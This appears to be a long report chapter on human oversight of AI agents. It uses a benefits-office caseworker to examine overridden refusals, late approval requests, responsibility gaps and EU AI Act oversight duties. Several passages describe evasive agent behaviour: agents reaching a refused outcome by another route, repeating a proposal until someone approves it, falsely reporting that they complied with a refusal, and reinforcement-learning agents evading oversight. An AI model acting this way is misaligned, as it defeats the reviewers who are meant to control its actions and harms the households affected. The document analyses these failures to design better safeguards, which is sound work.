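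Managers often have good reasons to reverse a refusal. A caseworker can make a mistake, and her manager may know about a fraud investigation that she isn't allowed to see. An office creates a more serious problem when it sends refusals to a manager but lets approvals take effect immediately. Suppose a caseworker wrongly refuses ten suspensions and wrongly approves ten others. A careful manager who reads only the refusals will correct those ten mistakes, so the office will recover its overpayments, but ten honest households will lose their money without a second review. The manager could reduce this imbalance by also reading a sample of approvals before the payments stop.

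### Agents that try another route

A refusal can also fail without anybody reversing it, because the agent may reach the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to choose between forbidding an agent to read a file of passwords and forbidding anything that requires the password. If a user forbids only reading the file, the agent might get the password from somewhere else.

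The caseworker's wider refusal might read "Do not reduce this household's income because of this mismatch". The software also has to enforce it, because an agent may not recognise that its new plan has the effect she ruled out.

An agent can also weaken a refusal by repeating its request, since it needs only one approval. If a caseworker has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular suspension each time she sees it, and the agent proposes it five times, the chance that she approves it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This assumes that each decision is independent. A caseworker who remembers the file will probably do better, but independence is more realistic if the requests go to five colleagues who don't know about one another's refusals. The office could require new evidence before the agent proposes the same suspension again, and tell the next reviewer what is new.

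Reviewers may also want to know whether the agent respected a refusal. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record such as an audit log. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a check should compare the actual state with the user's goal and the applicable limits, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the caseworker, this means checking the household's payment record, because the agent's message that it "complied with the refusal" could be wrong.

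### Requests that arrive too late

Sometimes the agent has already acted when the approval request appears. Suppose the agent tells the bank at nine to stop Friday's payment, and the office can withdraw the instruction until four. If the caseworker sees the request at ten, she still has a real decision, because refusing will restore the payment in time. If she sees it at five, refusing can't save Friday's payment, so "Refuse" is a pseudo-option and the approval request is in effect a notification.

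An action with several steps can be partly finished before anyone is asked to approve it. The agent might write to the employer about the household's earnings before it asks permission to suspend the payment. The caseworker can still refuse the suspension, but the employer already has the letter. If she cares about the household's privacy, the agent should have asked her before writing. Zhu and Cai distinguish between agents that only recommend, agents that take reversible actions with approval, and agents that change things directly. A single agent can do all three in one case, so the office has to decide for each step whether the agent should ask first.

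Notifying the caseworker after a suspension can still be useful, because she might arrange an emergency payment or warn the household before its rent is due. The screen should offer those responses and a button marked "I have read this" instead of an approval button. Otherwise the log will appear to show that she authorised the suspension. An office can check for this by comparing the time of each approval with the last moment a refusal could have stopped the action. If 30 of 200 approvals came after that moment, the office asked for approval too late in 15% of those files.

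Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Similarly, a restore button does not prove that a caseworker has effective control if the caseworker first sees it after the household's rent is overdue.

### Knowing that one's choice may not count

Reviewers who learn that others can reverse their decisions may check less carefully. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5% of files, and preventing a wrongful suspension is worth 100 points to the caseworker. If checking a file always reveals any error in it, each check is worth 5 points to her on average. If skipping a check saves her effort worth 3 points, she checks. But if only half of her correct refusals stand, each check is worth 2.5 points, which is too little to justify the effort. In this example, she would stop checking once fewer than 60% of her correct refusals took effect.

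The calculation depends on how often her correct refusals are reversed, which an overall reversal rate doesn't show. If her team leader reverses 40% of her refusals, but only mistaken ones, she has as much reason to check as before, so it would help her to know why he reversed them. The calculation also leaves out other motives. She may check because she thinks it is her duty, or because a written objection could help the household later even if the office overrules it now.

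The experimental evidence is indirect. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants who could adjust the estimates made less accurate predictions than those who couldn't, but were more confident in them (48 out of 100, compared with 41). Having a say seems to make people more confident, but the comparison doesn't show how hard people work when their choice may not count, because the other group had no adjustments to make.

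In the drone experiment described earlier, people felt responsible for a crash that none of their available actions could have prevented. But they didn't know this when they acted, so their answers don't show how they would have felt if somebody had told them beforehand. Psychologists also describe social loafing, in which people try less hard in a group than alone. This is weaker evidence about a lone reviewer whose manager can overrule her, because a member of a group may be relying on the others to do the work.

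None of these findings comes from telling people who review an AI's actions that their decisions might not take effect, and then measuring how carefully they work. To test this, researchers could give reviewers the same files, tell some that every refusal stands and others that only half or a tenth do, and compare how long they spend, how many errors they find and how responsible they feel.

Even if reviewers did work less carefully after learning that some of their decisions don't bind, hiding this from them would be a poor solution. The caseworker will notice when a payment stops despite her refusal, and she may then assume that her other refusals don't count either. The office would do better to make more of her decisions final. Where it doesn't intend to act on her answer, it could stop asking and give her more time for the files where it does.

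### What to tell the reviewer about her decision

The caseworker needs four pieces of information, which might look like this on her screen:

- Whether her decision is final: "If you refuse, the payment continues unless a team leader reverses your decision by four o'clock on Thursday."
- Who can reverse it: "Your team leader can do so, must give a reason and will notify you. The agent cannot suspend or reduce this payment on the same evidence."
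- Whether the action has begun: "The agent wrote to the employer on Monday. It has not contacted the bank."
- What happened after earlier refusals: "A colleague refused this suspension last week because the dates of birth differ. The agent has added no new evidence."

The deadline matters because a refusal can be provisional until then and final afterwards. If the caseworker knows that her team leader has until Thursday to reverse her refusal, she can send him her reasons on Wednesday. The message about reversals should cover software as well as people, because the nightly rule from the earlier example could stop the payment without a team leader's involvement.

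Information about whether the action has begun should come from the systems that carry it out, such as the payment system. If they can't confirm it, the screen should display "not yet confirmed", which would at least prompt the caseworker to call the payments team.

The history of refusals can cover more than one file. Suppose the office tells the reviewer that team leaders reversed 12 of the last 40 refusals in cases like this one, 9 of them because the household later confirmed the earnings. She learns that most refusals stand and that contacting the household might settle the matter. She can learn more from this history than from the official rules, because a reviewer may have a formal power to override the agent, even a legal one, and still find that managers reverse most of her refusals.

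However, a colleague's refusal can sway the reviewer as much as the agent's recommendation can, so the office could withhold both until she has recorded her own view.

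## Who answers for the outcome, and what telling reviewers does

On Monday the caseworker approves a suspension, and the payment stops on Friday. Three weeks later the household proves that the earnings belonged to someone with a similar name, but by then it has missed its rent and owes a late fee. When the household complains, the office checks the log and finds only the caseworker's name.

The household, the office's lawyer and the caseworker's manager may all ask who is responsible, but they are likely to mean different things.

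### Five meanings of "responsible"

| Meaning | What it asks | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | What led to it? | The agent's match, the office's decision to use the agent and the caseworker's click |
| Having a duty in a role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The caseworker had to read the file, and her manager had to leave her time to do so |
| Deserving blame | Who fell short without an excuse? | Her manager, if he gave her 240 files a day after she had warned him |
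| Legal liability | Who must pay compensation or a penalty? | Perhaps the office, even if nobody there was careless |
| Accountability | Who must explain the outcome and answer for it? | The head of the office, who never saw the file |

A caseworker who reads the file carefully and is fooled by a forged record helps to cause a wrongful suspension, but she has done her duty and deserves no blame. A colleague neglects her duty if she approves a suspension without opening the file, even when the suspension is correct and harms nobody.

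Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility from accountability. A responsibility is an obligation that somebody set in advance, while accountability is a readiness to explain one's actions, judgements or omissions to others. Accountability doesn't require an explicit obligation. For example, the head of the office had no duty to check this file, but she still has to explain to the household what went wrong.

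The household needs its money as well as an explanation. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that accountability covers much more than blame, including who must revise a decision and deal with an error. An office that only assigns blame might discipline the caseworker and leave the faulty matching rule running.

"The developer" can also be more than one company. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that one company may supply the underlying model, another may build the agent, and a third organisation may use it. If they haven't agreed who investigates a false match, each can send the household to the others.

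### Whether there is anyone to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither of them can predict.
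3. Therefore, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The benefits agent might create such a gap if it learned from old files to treat two surnames as spellings of the same name. No programmer wrote that rule, and the caseworker couldn't see it.

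But people can know that a system will make mistakes without being able to predict each one. Suppose the office tests the agent on 10,000 files and finds 20 false matches. If it then runs the agent on 50,000 similar files, it should expect about 100. It can't name the households in advance, but it chose to expose them to a known risk, and it can fairly be asked why and what it did to protect them. A developer who releases an agent without testing it can fairly be asked the same questions.

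Sometimes a household suffers even though everybody took reasonable care. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in these cases. The same can happen without AI, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that a careful doctor had good reason to prescribe. The office can still promise in advance to compensate every household whose payment it wrongly stops, whether or not anybody was at fault.

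Other philosophers have argued that people remain responsible for the machines they use. Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) describes people and robots as collaborators, with the people in charge because they set the goals, supervise the robot and can change or stop it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the problem into several gaps, including one in blame and one in public accountability. This distinction is useful for the benefits office, which might close the accountability gap by publishing its error rates even if nobody deserves blame for a particular error.

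Agreeing in advance who is responsible works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. A rule can make the office pay and its head answer complaints, but it can't make the caseworker deserve blame for a mistake she had no way to detect, even if she signed a form accepting "full responsibility".

Sharing responsibility can also lead to social loafing. For this reason, Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. She adds that users may treat the computer as another member of the group and pass some of their responsibility to it. The office could reduce this risk by giving each duty to one named person. If the caseworker is responsible for comparing identities and her team leader for checking that the household has had a chance to reply, neither can assume that the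 other will do both.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with little control over a complex automated system can bear the moral and legal consequences when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Some people call such an operator a "liability sponge".

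Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, whereas Elish worried that the wrong person would be. Both can happen in the same case. Even if nobody clearly deserves blame for a false match, the office may still blame the caseworker, whose name is in the log.

An arrest in Detroit has some features of a moral crumple zone. Green (2022) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

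That figure makes both the investigators and their chief look worse. Anyone who knew how unreliable the matches were had a strong reason to check this one, and Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. But the chief ran a department that used such a system. The investigators weren't helpless, so some blame may have been fair, but it was unfair to treat their failure as the whole explanation.

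The operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq had much less control. Cummings describes how the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its displays were confusing and often wrong, and its operators were poorly trained and had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They formally had the power to prevent the errors and the deaths, but a veto is of little use if it expires before the operator understands the display.

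*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that people who work with a far more capable system may correctly feel that they contribute little to its results. Outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate these people's contribution and hold them responsible for bad outcomes even when they were right to trust the system.

Suppose the agent alone would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 files and the caseworker catches five. Her name is on the other 45, but a manager who counts them against her is mostly measuring the agent's performance. He needs to know how many of those 45 files contained evidence of the mistake. If ten did, he can ask her to explain those ten. He should ask the developer and the office about the other 35.

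Elish's argument relies on well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how people can blame the wrong person but not how often they do. A careless reviewer might also misuse the idea by calling herself a crumple zone. Whether she is one depends on what power, time and information she had.

### How oversight rules can protect leaders

Green argues more broadly that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and companies avoid accountability. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents. He lists 20 as restricting solely automated decisions, 14 as emphasising human discretion and 7 as calling for meaningful human input.

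He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and move accountability from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the staff who have to use it. Agencies can promote the algorithm as better than people and then defend it by pointing to the people who check it. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns.

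A court ruling in the US state of Wisconsin contains a similar tension. It allowed judges to consider scores from a risk assessment tool called COMPAS when sentencing, but not to let the scores determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can't improve decisions without changing some of them.

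A caseworker is in a similar position if her office tells her to "make full use of the agent but exercise independent judgement". Her manager can fault her for relying on the agent too much if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring it if she overrides a correct one. She can't tell from the instruction, before she decides, which files call for following the agent and which for overriding it.

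Green's first finding may be too pessimistic about some kinds of review. Much of his evidence concerns people judging predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In the experiment with four approval screens described earlier, a better screen more than halved approvals of unsafe actions. Green also accepts that better design might help somewhat.

His second finding doesn't depend entirely on the first. He argues that even a reviewer who caught every error would draw attention away from the decision to use the algorithm. This is plausible, but his examples can't show how often leaders escape accountability. They don't always escape it, since staff at Poland's job centres could also change the algorithm's results, and the tool still came to an end after a constitutional ruling.

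As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing, showing that its use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't need more human discretion than the algorithm allows, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for what is at stake. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it also needs evidence that they can do the job. Green recommends experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the algorithm is in use. Second, the agency must publish its justification and get it approved by the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

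The benefits office could test its caseworkers' attention with planted errors, as described earlier, before it adopts the agent. If they missed most of the false matches, the office could improve the screen, shorten the queue or decide not to use the agent. If it went ahead without changes, it couldn't reasonably call the next missed match a surprise or blame it on one caseworker alone.

This approach takes time, and council members may not understand the evidence. Leaders could also use the council's approval to avoid blame, as they now use the reviewer's. Somebody would still have to answer for individual cases. Green doesn't think operators should be immune. He thinks how accountable they are should depend on whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all and whether people could reasonably have overseen it.

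### Whether the agent can be responsible

People are willing to hold an AI system responsible. In the drone experiment, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible for the crash. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, something that can deserve praise or blame. Most philosophical accounts reserve moral agency for beings with abilities that adult humans typically have and computers lack.

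Faas and colleagues also warn that, in practice, a reviewer who regards the AI as a moral agent may assume it has already taken moral considerations into account. The caseworker might think the agent had weighed the risk of eviction against the risk of overpayment, when it had only compared two income figures.

The agent can cause a suspension and write an explanation for it. But it has no money to compensate the household, and nothing happens to it if its explanation is false. Calling it responsible would leave the household with nobody who could put things right.

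People can hold a company responsible, even though it isn't human, because unlike an AI system it has assets and officers who can answer questions and change what it does. A law could give an AI system an insurance policy or a compensation fund. That might help the household, but people would have to pay for the fund and manage it, so the system would be responsible only in name.

Future AI systems might have the abilities that moral agency requires, and some of them might then deserve blame. The people around them wouldn't necessarily deserve less blame as a result. A manager who gives a capable employee far too much work shares the blame for the employee's mistakes, even though the employee is also a moral agent.

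### Telling people that they are accountable

So far we have considered who should answer for a mistake. Another question is whether people make fewer mistakes when they know they will have to answer for them.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

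Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Participants again did simulated flying tasks, and some knew they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but those accountable for responding quickly or keeping the aircraft on target did not. Cummings reports that accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission and improved performance overall.

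The difference between the groups matters to the benefits office because managers can measure speed more easily than accuracy. If the caseworker's only regular meeting with her manager is about how many files she has cleared, she is accountable for her speed when she should be accountable for her accuracy.

Professionals may respond differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots careful, because conscientious people may tend both to feel accountable and to check. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*,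 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent experiment that separated information about responsibility from information about errors. Participants chose between job applicants with help from an AI system's recommendations. Some received only general information, some learned that the system could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who knew about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who knew about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

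This is the most direct evidence on what a sentence such as "You are responsible for this decision" achieves, but the study is small. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports 93 participants, or about 31 for each kind of information if the groups were equal, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The result for system errors is more encouraging about warnings than the study of recruiters, which couldn't isolate the effect of warnings.

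Experiments in which people expect to be held to account have had mixed results:

- In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but among accountable participants this difference disappeared.
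- Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an AI agent and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. They shared more with the agent and scored lower themselves, while the agent scored higher. The combined score didn't change significantly.
- Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on why employees deliberately leave an AI system's output unchecked, even when it contains systematic errors. They identify a lack of accountability for monitoring as the underlying cause.

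Wilkins's result shows that accountability changes what people try to do, which may not be what the organisation wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer to somebody may try to anticipate that person's preferences and make worse decisions as a result. If the caseworker knows that her manager wants more suspensions, having to explain herself to him could make her approve more of them.

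According to research that Wilkins reviews, accountability tends to help most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. The office could tell caseworkers on their first day that someone will ask them about a random sample of their decisions, both approvals and refusals. That person could come from another team and have no target for suspensions.

None of this research shows how long the benefit lasts. A caseworker who expects an interview this afternoon may read every line, but she might be less careful if nobody has questioned her for a year.

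### How other people judge a reviewer who disagreed

Reviewers also have to consider what others will think of an override that goes wrong. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) asked US adults to imagine they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it.

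For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. Accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable when the AI had recommended the standard treatment, but rejecting a recommendation for an unusual treatment did not have a comparable effect.

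Participants in such studies read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. The participants' judgment also has some basis, because a good system's finding is evidence and a radiologist ought to have a reason for dismissing it. But jurors see only the warning that turned out to be right, not the others that the radiologist dismissed correctly. If nine out of ten warnings are false alarms, dismissing one may have been reasonable, and jurors need to know that rate to judge her fairly.

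The fear of such a verdict gives a reviewer a reason to agree with the system even when she has doubts, and agreeing can do harm. BrainFacts describes research in which an AI system gave radiologists incorrect results. The less experienced radiologists' accuracy in detecting cancer fell from around 80% to about 22%, and that of very experienced ones fell to 45%. These radiologists were not being sued, so a fear of liability might add to an influence that is already strong.

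The caseworker won't face a jury, but she can have the same incentive if one kind of mistake comes to light more often than the other. Suppose that audits discover 60% of wrongful refusals, because overpayments appear in the accounts. The office learns of only 20% of wrongful suspensions, because many households don't know how to complain. Even if her manager treats both mistakes equally, refusing is the safer choice for her only when she is more than 75% sure that the agent is wrong:

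0.2*q* > 0.6(1 − *q*), so *q* > 0.75,

where *q* is the probability that the agent is wrong. The office could find more of the wrongful suspensions by contacting a random sample of suspended households.

### A fair statement of responsibility

An office can put much of this in writing before anything goes wrong. A statement for the benefits office might contain the following:

| Part | Possible content |
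|---|---|
| What the caseworker answers for | Reading the file, comparing the identity details on the screen and giving her honest reason. She doesn't answer for errors that the file could not reveal |
| What the developer answers for | Testing the matching software, disclosing its known weaknesses and making sure that the screen correctly describes what the agent did |
| What the office answers for | The decision to use the agent, the available options, the caseworker's workload and training, and restoring payments and compensating households |
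| What the office records | What the screen displayed, which options she had, her answer and reason, and any later reversal |
| How she can escalate | She can send a doubtful file to a named team leader. The payment continues until he answers, and the file doesn't count towards her daily target |
| Protection for refusals | A refusal that she makes in good faith won't count against her, even if it proves wrong |

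The division of responsibility follows what each party can do. The caseworker can compare two dates of birth, but she can't test the matching software or shorten her own queue. The division is also specific enough for people to check. She can show that she has met a duty to compare "the identity details on the screen", whereas a duty to ensure "that the suspension is correct" would make her answerable for everything that could go wrong. An internal statement can't change what the law requires of the office or the developer.

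Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which a person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. Here, one judgement is that two records belong to the same person. If the caseworker can't defend that judgement, the office needs somebody who can. Otherwise it is what Ye calls an unowned judgement, one that affects people although nobody is prepared to take responsibility for it.

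The record protects the caseworker only if it includes what she saw. A log entry that reads "Approved, 10:42" doesn't show that the dates of birth were missing from her screen. But a very detailed record can become surveillance, as Ye warns. The office could keep what it needs to reconstruct a disputed decision without recording her mouse movements.

Escalation works only if it causes the caseworker little trouble. If passing files on makes it harder to meet her target of 40 a day, she will soon stop doing it. She could also abuse escalation by sending every difficult case to her team leader and overloading him. If a fifth of all files reach him, the office should find out whether the agent's evidence is too weak, the instructions are unclear or the caseworkers need more training.

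Protection for refusals matters because people notice and question a refusal more readily than an approval. "Good faith" should mean that the reviewer read the file and gave a reason she believed. The protection shouldn't cover someone who refuses everything to avoid blame, since wrongly continued payments also do harm. Honest approvals deserve similar protection, or reviewers would have a new incentive to refuse.

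She also needs to be able to admit that she didn't understand something. Ye describes research in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy or careless, so their organisations couldn't develop shared rules for using it well. Similarly, a caseworker who expects a reprimand for saying "I couldn't follow how the agent matched these records" will probably just approve the suspension, and the office won't learn that its screen is confusing.

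A different screen might add only one line, "You are responsible for this decision", above the "Approve" button. If she makes a mistake and says she took her review for a formality, her manager can now point to that line. But she is no more able to prevent the mistake than before, because the line doesn't give her another minute or another option, or show her that the dates of birth differ.

The line could still help if she had wrongly believed a colleague would check the file after her. But telling her "Nobody else will review this suspension before Friday" would correct that mistake more precisely and give her a reason to look again.

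Before adding any such line, the office can check how the caseworker would carry out each duty in its statement. If she has to compare addresses, both must be on her screen. If she has to read every document, her queue must be short enough to allow it. If she cannot carry out a duty, the office should change her working conditions or take on that duty itself.

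## What laws and official guidance require

An office that gave its caseworkers a statement like this would be doing more than most laws require. The rules on human oversight deal mainly with the reviewer's competence and her power to say no. We can compare them by whether they require anyone to tell the reviewer four things: what the system's limits are, which alternatives she has, that she can override the system, and who is accountable for the result.

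### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, contains the most detailed rules. They apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. If the benefits office were in an EU country, the rules would probably cover its agent. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation using the system the "deployer".

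The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. If the provider knew that an agent made far more mistakes when it matched records by name alone, it would have to include this in the instructions, which would help a caseworker decide which files to read closely.

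But the instructions are addressed to the deployer, so the developer can meet its duty even if the office never shows them to the caseworker. The instructions must also describe human oversight measures, but a developer may not know that this office can request a payslip. They must give the developer's name and contact details too, but these don't establish who is accountable to the household.

Article 14 is more concerned with the reviewer herself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

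- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

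This covers the system's limits fairly well and is strong on the power to refuse. A system with a disconnected stop button probably could not comply. The words "safe state" also bear on the fallback outcome. If the caseworker stops the agent halfway through a batch, somebody must have decided beforehand whether payments continue for the unfinished files.

However, Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to refuse, but it doesn't require anyone to tell her about a third option. With only "Approve" and "Refuse" on her screen, the caseworker can override every suspension the agent proposes, even if she doesn't know that requesting a payslip is possible. A lawyer might reply that she may decide "not to use" the system, and then handle the file by hand and request a payslip under the office's normal procedure. But she would still have to know that option existed. Someone could also argue that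 she doesn't properly understand the system's limitations unless she knows which responses its designer removed. This seems a stretch where the office removed the option as a matter of policy, because the article concerns the limitations of the system rather than the office's policies.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to tell the reviewer who is accountable, and it leaves unclear whether her refusal has to be final. If a team leader reverses her refusal, she has still overridden the agent. If a nightly rule stops the payment anyway, whether she has overridden the agent may depend on whether that rule is part of the AI system or the office's older software, though the household's payment stops either way.

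The Act requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force in circumstances like those of the Detroit arrest might therefore be exempt.

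### What it requires of the office

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker who needs her manager's permission for every refusal hardly has that authority. The article doesn't define "support", which could plausibly include enough time to read each file.

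The article also does not list what the training must contain. An office would struggle to defend as sufficient any training that never mentioned the caseworker's power to refuse, but it could more easily defend training that left out payslip requests. The office remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

The household has a clearer right to information than the caseworker does. An office that uses a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. Employers must also inform workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work. This duty would cover a system that rates the caseworker's performance, but probably not one that proposes suspensions for her to review. Neither provision requires the office to tell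 her who is responsible for a wrongful suspension.

Two other duties could help her indirectly. If the office has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Caseworkers are likely to notice such problems first, so the office needs a way for them to report problems. The office must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The logs might show that the dates of birth were missing from her screen, but only if the agent recorded what it displayed. The office may also have deleted the logs already if the household complains after seven months.

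### When the duties apply

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed their dates but not their wording. All three now apply:

- from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits;
- from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

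The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The dates depend on the type of system, so the provider's and deployer's duties for the benefits agent begin on the same day.

Under the amended transitional rules, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that started using its agent in January 2027 and never changed it significantly could therefore run it for three and a half years before these duties applied. A bank that did the same with a credit-scoring system might never have to comply.

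The amendment also moves AI in machinery, such as factory robots, mainly under the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission has to add requirements to those rules that reflect the AI Act's. For other products, the Commission may limit certain AI Act requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It can't limit Article 26 in this way.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems. The amendment weakened this duty by adding that they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it also covers a company whose programmers use coding agents. But a general course on AI could satisfy it without explaining what happens when a programmer refuses an agent's request.

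This may be all that the Act offers many programmers. Nannini and colleagues map common types of agent to the laws that apply to them. They class recruitment agents as high-risk, along with finance agents that assess people's creditworthiness. For a typical coding agent, they list the Act's transparency rules and, for some software, EU cybersecurity law. Many of the approval requests that researchers have studied would therefore fall outside Articles 13, 14 and 26.

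Even where those articles apply, they don't specify how to design an approval request. The Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes describing the technologies that an assessment body is qualified to examine. It also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. AESIA, Spain's national AI supervisor, has produced a guideline on Article 14.

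A European standard could have more practical influence. Developers who follow an officially recognised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In April 2026, the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a confidential working draft, and the standards bodies hoped to finish the programme by the end of the year. If the final version requires approval requests to list the available responses and the effect of a refusal, many reviewers will get information that the Act doesn't guarantee them.

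Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, may also evade oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. Article 14 may not solve this problem. A reviewer can override an agent's output, but if the agent then reaches the same result another way, its developer might argue that this is a new output that nobody has overridden.

### Whether the law can require awareness of automation bias

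People disagree about whether a regulator could ever enforce Article 14's reference to automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define how well reviewers must recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

Being aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee careful work. The caseworker could define the term correctly and still approve the next suspension without comparing the dates of birth.

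Another problem is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which can move the agent's recommendation further down the screen but can't shorten the caseworker's queue. The office controls her workload, but Article 26, which sets out its duties, doesn't mention automation bias. If she approves files without reading them, the provider and the office can blame each other, pointing to the office's targets or the design of the screen.

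One advantage of the duty is that a regulator can check compliance without knowing what reviewers are thinking, because the provider only has to enable them to remain aware of the bias. The regulator can ask whether the instructions explain the bias, whether the evidence is as easy to see as the recommendation, and whether the developer tested how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations.

Such tests already exist in other fields. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight of automated decisions, describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she found each one. The planted errors described earlier work the same way. An office's results would give a regulator something to compare, although the Act doesn't say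 how many missed errors are too many.

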